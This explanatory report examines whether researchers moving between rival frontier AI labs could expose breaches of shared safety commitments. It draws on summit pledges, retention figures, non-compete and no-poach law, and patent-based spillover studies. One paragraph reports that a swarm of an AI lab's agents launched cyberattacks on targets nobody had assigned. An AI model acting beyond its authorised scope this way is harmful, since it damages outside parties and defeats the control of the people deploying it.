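# Staff moves between rival AI labs as an informal check on safety commitments

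## What could staff moves reveal about a rival lab's safety promises?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and xAI (Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX). They compete for customers and computing power. They also hire from the same small pool of researchers and engineers, who often move between them.

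A mover, meaning a person who leaves one frontier lab and joins another, remembers how the old employer worked. Much of what movers remember is know-how, the technical knowledge that would help a rival build better models. They also remember compliance facts, such as whether the old employer ran a safety test it had promised to run. Frontier labs have made a number of safety promises, several of them jointly, and outsiders can rarely check whether the labs keep them. If a lab breaks a promise that its rivals have also made, those rivals may hear of it from the people they hire, so movers might work as an informal check.

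### The promises the labs share

A shared commitment is a safety promise that several labs have made, either jointly or in matching terms. A breach is conduct that breaks such a promise. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a breach isn't necessarily illegal.

AI labs have a mixed early record of keeping their safety promises. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The lapse was easy to notice because the institute knew what access it had received.

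In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

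Each lab writes its own safety framework, but the frameworks make promises in similar terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several frontier labs, has described the common pattern. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It also states when it will test for those capabilities and how the results will affect its decision to develop or release the model. In one such test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the help raises the success rate.

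On 29 September 2026, all five frontier labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

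The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its preamble, which the French presidency published in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. The list of signatories changed within a day. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn). The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign,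 as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), and xAI is on neither list. Of the five frontier labs, only Anthropic and OpenAI have even a moral obligation to follow it.

The developers who signed promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also promised mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a lab that turned an evaluator away could argue that it had not broken its promise.

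An employee who moves to a rival lab could reveal whether their former lab ran its tests on the date its framework required, or whether it has a working way to halt a model in training. These facts are usually visible only from inside, whereas anyone can see whether a lab has published a framework. But the promise has to be definite enough for a former employee to tell whether the lab broke it. An engineer who remembers that testing felt rushed knows something about the lab's habits, but may not know of any commitment it broke.

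### Why a rival's conduct matters, and why it is hard to see

Keeping a safety promise can mean giving up time and revenue. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. On the day of the accord, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". A lab that holds back keeps its place in the market if its rivals do the same. But if they only say they are holding back, it falls behind and another lab's model still brings the risk it hoped to reduce.

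Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based much of his case for slower progress on the concern that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But a favourable response doesn't commit either of them to slowing down, and Amodei's argument depends on labs doing so together.

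Whether a lab gains from holding back can depend on how confident it is that its rival will do the same. Suppose a lab gains *g* by holding back when its rival also does, and loses *c* by holding back when the rival presses on, both compared with not holding back. If the lab thinks its rival will keep the promise with probability *p*, it expects to gain from holding back when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If the loss is three times the gain, the lab needs to be more than 75 per cent confident in its rival. News of a breach that cuts its confidence from 85 to 70 per cent would be enough to end its restraint. A false rumour that lowered its confidence by the same amount would have the same effect, even if both labs had been keeping their word.

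Real labs have other reasons to keep their promises, including fear of an accident and the views of their own staff, and they sometimes act without waiting for others. But a lab that cares about its competitive position has reason to want good information about its rivals, and it has little. It can see the models and reports a rival releases, but not the tests the rival did not run, the warnings it did not act on, or the models it did not release.

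In 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball noted that the newspaper had seen company emails. Ignoring a warning is not necessarily a breach of a shared commitment, and this news came out through the press, not through a rival's new hire. Still, the case shows that people inside OpenAI knew of the warnings months before the public did.

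### Five steps from a breach to a rival

For a breach to come to light through a staff move, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone witnesses the breach. A witness here is an employee who knows facts from which a person could recognise the breach, whether or not the employee has recognised it. An engineer may know the day on which colleagues began using a new model and have no idea that the safety tests came a week later.
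2. The witness leaves the lab. Many will stay, and people with a hand in the breach may have good reasons to.
3. The witness joins a rival. A witness who goes to a university, founds a start-up or retires may talk to all sorts of people, but that is a different route.
4. The witness says something usable. "They were careless over there" gives the new employer almost nothing. A model, a date and a missing test give it something it can look into, provided that the law and the witness's old contract allow the conversation.
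5. The rival judges the account and acts on it. Its managers have to decide whether they believe the witness, and then whether to raise the matter with the other lab, take it to an authority, loosen their own restraint or do nothing.

Each witness has to get through all five steps, but a breach with many witnesses gets many tries.

Hiring already passes some information about safety between labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he is right, these candidates are sharing a preference about a practice that everybody can already see, which is much easier than revealing a breach that a former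 employer would rather keep quiet.

Whistleblowing also starts with a witness, but the report goes to an authority or to the public. In the Paris Call, the governments promised secure and confidential channels through which employees and others could raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee who changes labs talks instead to a competitor, which cannot fine the old employer or compel it to produce documents, and which stands to gain from its embarrassment. Unlike a whistleblower, the employee may not intend to expose anyone, and may just mention while helping to plan a test at the new lab that the old one used to skip it.

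Inspectors are entitled to ask for a lab's test records, whereas staff who move to a rival know only what they happened to see before they left. Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the lab keeps its commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Amodei, Anthropic committed to this on its own in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Inspectors can also report that a lab kept its promise. A rival cannot conclude this from its new hires' silence, because everyone who witnessed a breach may have stayed at the lab.

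Still, the main attraction of staff moves as an informal check is that, unlike inspections, they don't require a lab's consent or a law to compel it. People were changing labs before anyone thought of using them as a check, and they would keep doing so if every joint declaration collapsed. Their moves can also provide information about labs that have declined to sign commitments or let evaluators in. And they may discourage breaches, since a manager who wants to skip a test has to consider that some of the colleagues who know about it might work for a competitor next year.

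The objections are also serious. A mover's account may be out of date or biased by a quarrel with a former boss, and the lab that hears it has a commercial motive to believe the worst. Karpf asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that the pacing proposal came from the head of the company that is winning the race. The same doubt applies to a lab that judges a rival's conduct by what its own recruits remember. A conversation about how a rival tests its models can also turn into one about how it builds them, so a lab that sets out to collect compliance facts may end up with stolen technology.

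### The example of Labs A and B

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these possibilities. Labs A and B both promise to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it, and to pause large training runs for three months. The pause is stricter than anything in the commitments above; Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Lab A keeps both promises. Lab B breaks one, in two versions of the case.

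In one version, Lab B skips a test. Its engineers want a new model that is good at writing code, and managers give it to them before the testers have started work. About 200 people know enough to recognise the breach: the testers, the engineers who set up access, the managers who approved it, and those users who remember the rule. Nobody has tried very hard to hide it, and some of the 200 may regard it as a scheduling slip.

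In the other version, Lab B secretly trains a large model during the pause. Ten people know about it, and they disguise the work as routine use of the company's computers. Each of them understands what would happen if it came out. Ten is an assumption and may be too low, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks and someone may ask what the chips are being used for. Each additional person who finds out makes this case more like the skipped test.

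The hidden run is commercially the worse of the two for Lab A, because it could give Lab B up to three months of progress while Lab A pauses. It also has only ten witnesses, one-twentieth as many as the other, and all ten have reason to keep quiet. Lab A also needs to find out quickly. If the first of the ten joins Lab A in the fifth month, the pause will already be over, and Lab A can only decide whether to agree to another one.

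## How often do staff move between rival labs, and what law lets them?

For Lab A to hear about Lab B's skipped test from a new recruit, one of the 200 witnesses has to resign and join Lab A rather than another employer. It is hard to say how often staff make such moves between real labs, because labs don't routinely publish where their former staff go. The available figures come from firms that compile public career profiles and from news reports about well-known researchers.

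### How many people leave

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used LinkedIn profiles to compare staff retention at the leading labs. Among employees hired at least two years earlier, 80 per cent were still at Anthropic at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

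If people leave at a steady rate, a two-year retention of *r* means that a share of 1 − √*r* leaves each year, or about 11 per cent at Anthropic and 18 per cent at OpenAI. These rates cover departures for any reason among fairly recent hires, who may be quicker to leave than people with ten years' service. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 per cent, but gave no new retention figures for the labs.

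*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's figures on how many people a lab hires for each one it loses. Zeki, a British firm that deals in data on technical talent, used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for every departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

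A high ratio of hires to departures can mean that few people leave or that the lab is growing very fast, and both seem to be true at Anthropic. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and about 97 per cent at OpenAI. At Anthropic's growth rate and its ratio of 22 hires per departure, a lab that started the year with 100 people would lose about seven. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. If Anthropic had lost seven people but grown only as fast as OpenAI, its ratio would have been about 14. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover one year.

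| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Research and engineering hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 20% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |
| xAI | no figure | no figure | no figure |

A person who leaves a lab may go to a university or a bank, so departures alone don't show how many people reach a rival. Zeki traced the people who left DeepMind in the year before its analysis and found that 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI, or 60 per cent in all. If about 12 per cent of DeepMind's staff leave each year and 60 per cent of them go to these three labs, about seven in every hundred staff move to a major rival annually. The 12 and 60 per cent figures come from different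 firms and cover different years and groups of staff, so the true number could easily be four or twelve.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire did not say how many moves each ratio was based on, so 8 to 1 could mean 16 people against 2, or 400 against 50.

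SignalFire also did not say whether it had adjusted the ratio for the size of the labs. It attributed part of the DeepMind gap to DeepMind's larger team, which suggests the ratio is a plain count of moves. If so, and if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, each OpenAI engineer was less than three times as likely to switch as each Anthropic engineer. A plain count would be more useful here, because every mover is a possible source of news, however many colleagues stayed behind.

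Both firms have an interest in publishing striking figures about talent. SignalFire promotes its tracking system in the same report and uses it to help the companies it invests in recruit. Public profiles also miss very short jobs, which many people would never add to LinkedIn. In July 2025 Cat Wu, the head of product for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and Boris Cherny, the tool's creator, left for the start-up Cursor. Both were back at Anthropic two weeks later, according to *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* from the Chinese business site 钛媒体.

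### The moves of 2025 and 2026

Well-known researchers tend to move in bursts. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated search of press coverage, found 41 direct moves between January 2025 and late August 2026. It covered the five frontier labs and two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Of the 41 moves, 24 were to Meta.

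Thirteen people joined Meta in June 2025 alone. They included Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who made up OpenAI's entire Zurich office. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI the same month, and Meta soon made him chief scientist of its superintelligence group.

The true number of moves must be far higher than 41, because newspapers seldom report when an ordinary engineer changes jobs. That engineer may be able to expose a breach as well as a famous scientist could, or better, having been closer to the work.

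In 2026 people moved mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. All six moves to OpenAI that Keenable counted were that year, as were five of the seven to Anthropic. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led DeepMind's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Nolan reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who like Jumper had worked on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, soon followed him. In August DeepMind also lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior people, but they left to found their own company rather than join a rival.

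That autumn, several people moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the opposite of the direction SignalFire had found. Cat Wu's last working day at Anthropic was 30 October. Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that she would lead product management for its core products, according to 凤凰网科技's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code负责人宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026), which cited Business Insider. Austin Lau, who had marketed Claude Code, announced his move to OpenAI at the same time. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the tool, announced his on 26 November, about a month after leaving Anthropic. *Claude Code灵魂人物，开始反思Vibe Coding的未来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reported both moves.

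The retention figures leave out xAI, but it has lost many senior people. Fortune (2026) reported that half of its founding team had left by February 2026. Anthropic had hired an xAI co-founder by July, according to *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Meta has both gained and lost people. A prominent researcher left its Superintelligence Labs for OpenAI, according to the trade press article *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

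Some people move through several labs quickly. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz both left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI in January 2026. That August, Zoph moved to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief (Fortune, 2025).

A well-known researcher who joins a rival lab may also have only outdated knowledge of their former employer. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that handles the largest training runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). But he had left OpenAI in early 2024, so anything he remembered about its testing was more than two years old.

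There is much less evidence about moves between American and Chinese labs, and Keenable's count includes no Chinese lab. In the best-known recent cases, researchers moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research at its AI lab, and that December Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist.

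Chinese labs may also employ fewer people with ties abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the people who wrote the Chinese lab DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had trained and worked only in China. At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. A Western lab might want to know whether a Chinese rival was keeping its commitments, but it probably shouldn't expect to find out from its recruits.

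### Some labs are harder to see into than others

Staff who change labs can carry news of a breach only to the labs they join. If SignalFire's 8-to-1 ratio counts moves from OpenAI to Anthropic against moves the other way, Anthropic had eight chances to hear how OpenAI ran its tests for each chance OpenAI had to hear about Anthropic's. OpenAI had so few recruits from Anthropic that it could have inferred little if none of them reported a breach.

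Rivals may therefore find it hard to check a lab that treats its staff well. Low turnover doesn't make a breach of safety commitments any less likely, and might make one easier to hide. A lab with unhappy staff is easier to learn about, whether or not it has done anything wrong, so a rival that hears more bad stories from that lab has to account for the larger number of people telling them.

Fast growth weakens this check further. At a lab that grows by 152 per cent in a year, at least 60 per cent of the staff at the end of the year joined during it. Many of those who leave the following year will not know about a breach that took place before they arrived.

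What staff know when they move also depends on their jobs. The named people who left Anthropic for OpenAI in autumn 2026 worked on product management, marketing and a coding tool. They might know when Anthropic's own staff started using a new model, but would be less likely to know whether testing for biological weapons risks had finished by then.

### California's ban on non-competes

Cat Wu could go from Anthropic to its main competitor within a week because both companies are in San Francisco, and California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. A non-compete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a time, typically six months to two years. California's present rule, section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, makes a contract void to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business.

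Employers used to argue that this left room for narrow restrictions, and some federal courts agreed. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had a contract that let him work for a competitor but barred him, for 18 months after leaving, from doing the same kind of work for clients he had served at the firm. The court held that even this limited term was void, reasoning that if the legislature had wanted to permit reasonable restraints, it could have written that into the statute.

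Many employers kept putting void terms in their contracts, and some employees believed the terms were binding. Two statutes that took effect in January 2024 address this. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including many former staff, in writing that the term was void. Section 16600.5 makes such a term unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. An employee can sue an employer who tries to enforce one and can recover legal costs.

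Section 16600.5 appears to cover a DeepMind researcher who signs a noncompete in London and later takes a job in San Francisco. A California court would probably refuse to enforce the agreement. But an English court might still enforce it against someone within its jurisdiction, and California's legislature cannot prevent that.

Despite the ban, a person who sells a business, or their share in one, can validly promise not to compete with the buyer. When a lab buys a start-up to get its team, the founders may therefore be bound by a non-compete while their engineers are not. Employers can also still protect their trade secrets, and staff remain bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements, so someone who moves to a rival may be unable to say much about their old job.

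California labs that want to keep staff mostly have to pay them to stay. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Shares that employees forfeit by leaving early can keep them almost as well as a non-compete. An employee who witnesses a breach of a safety commitment then has a reason to stay until the shares vest, which may be long afterward.

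### How much difference the ban makes

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known argument that California's rule changed how engineers behave. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), he tried to explain why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the cluster of computer firms around Boston, by pointing out that Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes and California courts did not.

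Gilson argued that engineers in California therefore carried what they had learned from firm to firm. Each firm would have preferred to keep its own employees' knowledge in-house, but all of them gained from the knowledge that new hires brought. News of a breached safety commitment would spread between labs in much the same way, although Gilson was concerned with technical knowledge. His evidence was a comparison of two regions that also differed in many other ways, including their business culture and products.

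Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested the idea in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using a monthly American household survey from 1994 to 2001 to study college-educated men in the computer industry. In any given month, those in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employer than those in computer clusters in other states, and roughly 40 per cent more likely than the sample average. Men in California's other computer clusters moved about as often, which suggests the cause is something about the state, possibly its law, rather than something specific to the Valley.

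Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, even though the state's ban on noncompete agreements protects nearly all of them. The economists had expected this because they thought rapid job changes are useful mainly where innovation is fast. Still, the result suggests that the ban makes it easier to change jobs but doesn't give people a reason to.

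Studies of places that changed their law make it easier to separate the law's effect from other regional differences. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an old antitrust statute that had also banned them. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors there and found that moves between employers fell by about 8 per cent relative to states that still did not enforce non-competes. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that this raised mobility by 11 per cent.

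These effects are much smaller than the 40 per cent gap between regions, and are probably closer to the law's own effect. They are also small next to the differences between labs under the same law. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in San Francisco, yet the retention figures imply that OpenAI lost people about 1.7 times as fast as Anthropic. Pay, morale and the company's prospects seem to affect how many people leave more than the ban does. The ban matters more for how soon they can start at a rival.

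### Paid to wait in Britain

British employers can use non-competes to delay a move to a rival. An English court will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court upheld a six-month non-compete against a senior recruitment consultant after deleting two words that made it too broad.

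Employers can also use garden leave, in which a departing employee spends a long notice period at home on full pay. Because they are still employed, they owe their employer loyalty and can't start work for the competitor.

Nolan reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, holds some AI researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months and pays their salaries while they do no work. Business Insider, which broke the story that April, said the practice affected staff in Britain. Google said it used such terms selectively. It isn't clear how many people the non-competes cover, but they haven't stopped researchers from leaving for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

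The delay could still make a mover's information less useful. Suppose that Lab B is in London and one of the ten people who know about its hidden training run resigns on the first day of the three-month pause. With six months of garden leave, that person can't start at Lab A until three months after the pause ends. If Lab B were in San Francisco, the same person could start at Lab A in the first week. During a long wait, the mover may also forget dates and details, and Lab B could put its records in order or change the practice.

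British governments have discussed reforming non-competes for years. In May 2023 the Conservative government said it would limit them to three months, but it never passed the law. The limit would not have applied to garden leave, so DeepMind could still have kept staff from joining rivals by giving them longer notice periods. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper, which has no legal force, with options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban. It took comments until February 2026.

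The United States has no national ban on non-compete agreements. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a rule against nearly all of them. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would pursue individual employers instead.

That leaves the matter largely to the states. Texas, where xAI's parent SpaceX has its headquarters, enforces non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope. A lab that moved its researchers from California to Texas could therefore slow their departure to rivals. Chinese law also allows non-competes, for up to two years, if the employer pays compensation. That is another reason Western labs should expect little news from Chinese recruits.

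### Why labs may not agree to leave each other's staff alone

American antitrust law forbids labs from agreeing not to hire each other's staff, because employers compete for workers much as they compete for customers, and an agreement to stop competing holds down pay. Such a deal would save the labs a great deal of money. It would also stop most of the staff moves through which a rival could learn of a broken safety commitment, so a lab with something to hide would have an extra reason to propose it.

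In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of companies not to make unsolicited approaches to each other's employees. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and Google dismissed the recruiter. The six companies settled with the department on the day it sued. They paid no fine and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements.

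Employees then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 people. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel offered $324.5 million, which the judge, Lucy Koh, rejected as too low. She approved a $415 million settlement in 2015. The next year the Justice Department announced it would treat plain no-poach agreements as crimes, though it has since struggled to win convictions at trial.

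Labs with offices in Europe face a similar rule. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to hire each other's staff.

The rule applies only to agreements, so a lab may decide for itself not to recruit from a particular rival, and it may raise pay until nobody wants to leave. Companies working together on a real joint project can sometimes agree not to recruit each other's staff from it, if the restriction is narrow and the project needs it. Labs that agreed to slow down together might try to use that exception by arguing that constant poaching would undermine trust between them. They would have to show why a pause in training required a limit on hiring, and the Justice Department rejected a comparable defence in 2010, when it said the companies' agreements went further than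 any collaboration between them needed.

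## What do movers know about a former employer's safety practices, and do they pass it on?

Suppose one of the 200 people who know about Lab B's skipped test moves to Lab A. Most of what that person remembers about Lab B has nothing to do with the test. Whether Lab A learns of the breach depends on how much of it the recruit saw and whether they mention it.

### Compliance facts and know-how

Some of what a mover remembers is plainly evidence about compliance. If Lab B gave its staff a new model on 3 June and began testing it on 10 June, those dates show that it broke its promise about testing, and they wouldn't help anybody build a better model. Other memories are plainly technical know-how, such as the mix of text and code on which Lab B trained the model. That could save a competitor months of work, but it has no bearing on the promise.

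Test results can reveal both whether a lab is keeping its safety commitments and what its models can do. Suppose Lab B tested how well novices could work through a simulated biological attack, and its unreleased model raised their success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. If a former Lab B employee passed that figure on to Lab A, Lab A could compare it with the limit in Lab B's published framework and see whether Lab B should add safeguards before release. Lab A would also learn how good the model is at biology.

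Figures for computing power carry a similar risk. A mover who says that a safety team got 1,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the total, has also disclosed that Lab B has 50,000. Saying that the team got a tenth of what Lab B had promised reveals the shortfall but not the total. A mover can also say that Lab B stopped encrypting copies of its models without saying where it keeps them. A hidden training run is harder to describe safely. To report on compliance, the mover has to reveal that the run exists, which is also what a competitor would most like to know, because it means a new product may be on the way.

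Movers can often avoid passing on know-how by giving dates and yes-or-no answers instead of scores and methods, but this makes their accounts harder to check. If a mover says only that the model went over the limit, Lab A has to trust the mover's reading of a test it can't see.

### Who would notice which breach

Different staff witness different breaches, and information about some breaches goes out of date much faster than information about others. Nobody has measured how fast, so the times below are rough estimates based on how often labs replace their models, budgets and systems.

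| Breach | Jobs that would notice | How long the knowledge stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or late evaluation | Testers, engineers who set up access to the model, managers who approve its use | Three to six months, until a newer model replaces it |
| Computing power promised to safety work but not given | Safety researchers, their managers, staff who allocate chips | About three months, until the next budget |
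| Weakened security | Security engineers, staff who run the systems that store the models | Days or weeks if the lab fixes the problem, longer if it doesn't |
| Hidden training run | The training team, data-centre staff, a few executives | Until the pause ends |
| Misleading public report | Staff who ran the tests, staff who wrote or approved the report | A year or more, for as long as outsiders rely on the report |

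A mover's account can stay true but become less useful as the former employer changes. If Lab B skipped a test in March, it may have new managers and a new testing schedule by December, and Lab A mainly wants to know whether it can trust Lab B now. An old breach is still some evidence about that, and two or three are better evidence.

A mover can discover a misleading safety report after leaving. If a tester leaves Lab B for Lab A in April and Lab B publishes its safety report in May, the tester may notice that the report omits a bad result. Movers can generally recognise the other breaches only if they saw or heard something while still at Lab B.

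Senior people don't always know more about a lab's safety practices. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in May 2024 that Sam Altman had given the board misleading information about the company's safety standards (Lazzaro, 2024). If she is right, a director who joined a rival could have repeated that information in good faith. Labs that keep projects secret from most of their staff also limit what any one mover can report.

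### What research on hiring shows

No study appears to have measured how information about compliance passes between companies. The closest research concerns technical knowledge, and much of it relies on patents. A patent cites earlier related patents, so citations give a rough record of how ideas pass from one firm to another. The inventors' names on successive patents also show who has changed employer.

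Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, compared the locations of later patents that cited important semiconductor patents with those of similar patents that did not. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, the citing patents were more likely to come from the same region as the patents they cited. Almeida and Kogut then traced patent holders' moves between firms and found that knowledge stayed more local where engineers often moved between local firms. This fits Gilson's argument about California, but it has the same weakness as his comparison of two regions.

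Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. Using a regression suited to counts, they found that a hiring firm was more likely to gain knowledge from the old employer when the firm relied less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

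Frontier labs rarely meet those conditions, because they build similar products and often hire people to continue their previous work. An engineer with familiar skills has less to teach because the firm already has those skills. That reasoning doesn't apply to safety information, since a lab doesn't already know whether a rival skipped a test. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore learn about each other's safety practices even from staff who bring few new skills.

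Both papers may overstate the effect of hiring, because firms tend to recruit people whose work already interests them. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) partly corrects for this by comparing a firm's citations to a recruit's old patents before and after the move, and by tracking similar patents whose inventors had not moved to the firm. Hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before hiring them. After allowing for this, their citations to a recruit's earlier patents roughly tripled after the move, from a very low base of about one per patent every 70 years to one every 25.

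Almost half of the increase came from recruits continuing to build on their own earlier work. Only a third came from staff who were neither recruits nor their collaborators. The recruits' share was expected to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas, but it lasted for years. A firm can therefore profit from what a recruit knows even if most of its staff never learn it.

This weakens the case that compliance facts will spread in the same way. An engineer can use know-how without telling anyone where it came from, but a compliance fact has no effect on Lab A until the mover tells somebody who understands what Lab B promised. The part of the increase that came from recruits' own work therefore has no equivalent for compliance facts.

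Movers also have less incentive to pass on what they know about safety practices than to use their technical skills. Lab A pays engineers to use those skills, and using them helps their careers. Remembering that Lab B tested a model a week late doesn't help movers do their work, unless their job is to plan tests. Patents are also public documents that anyone may read and cite, whereas Lab B's testing dates are probably confidential.

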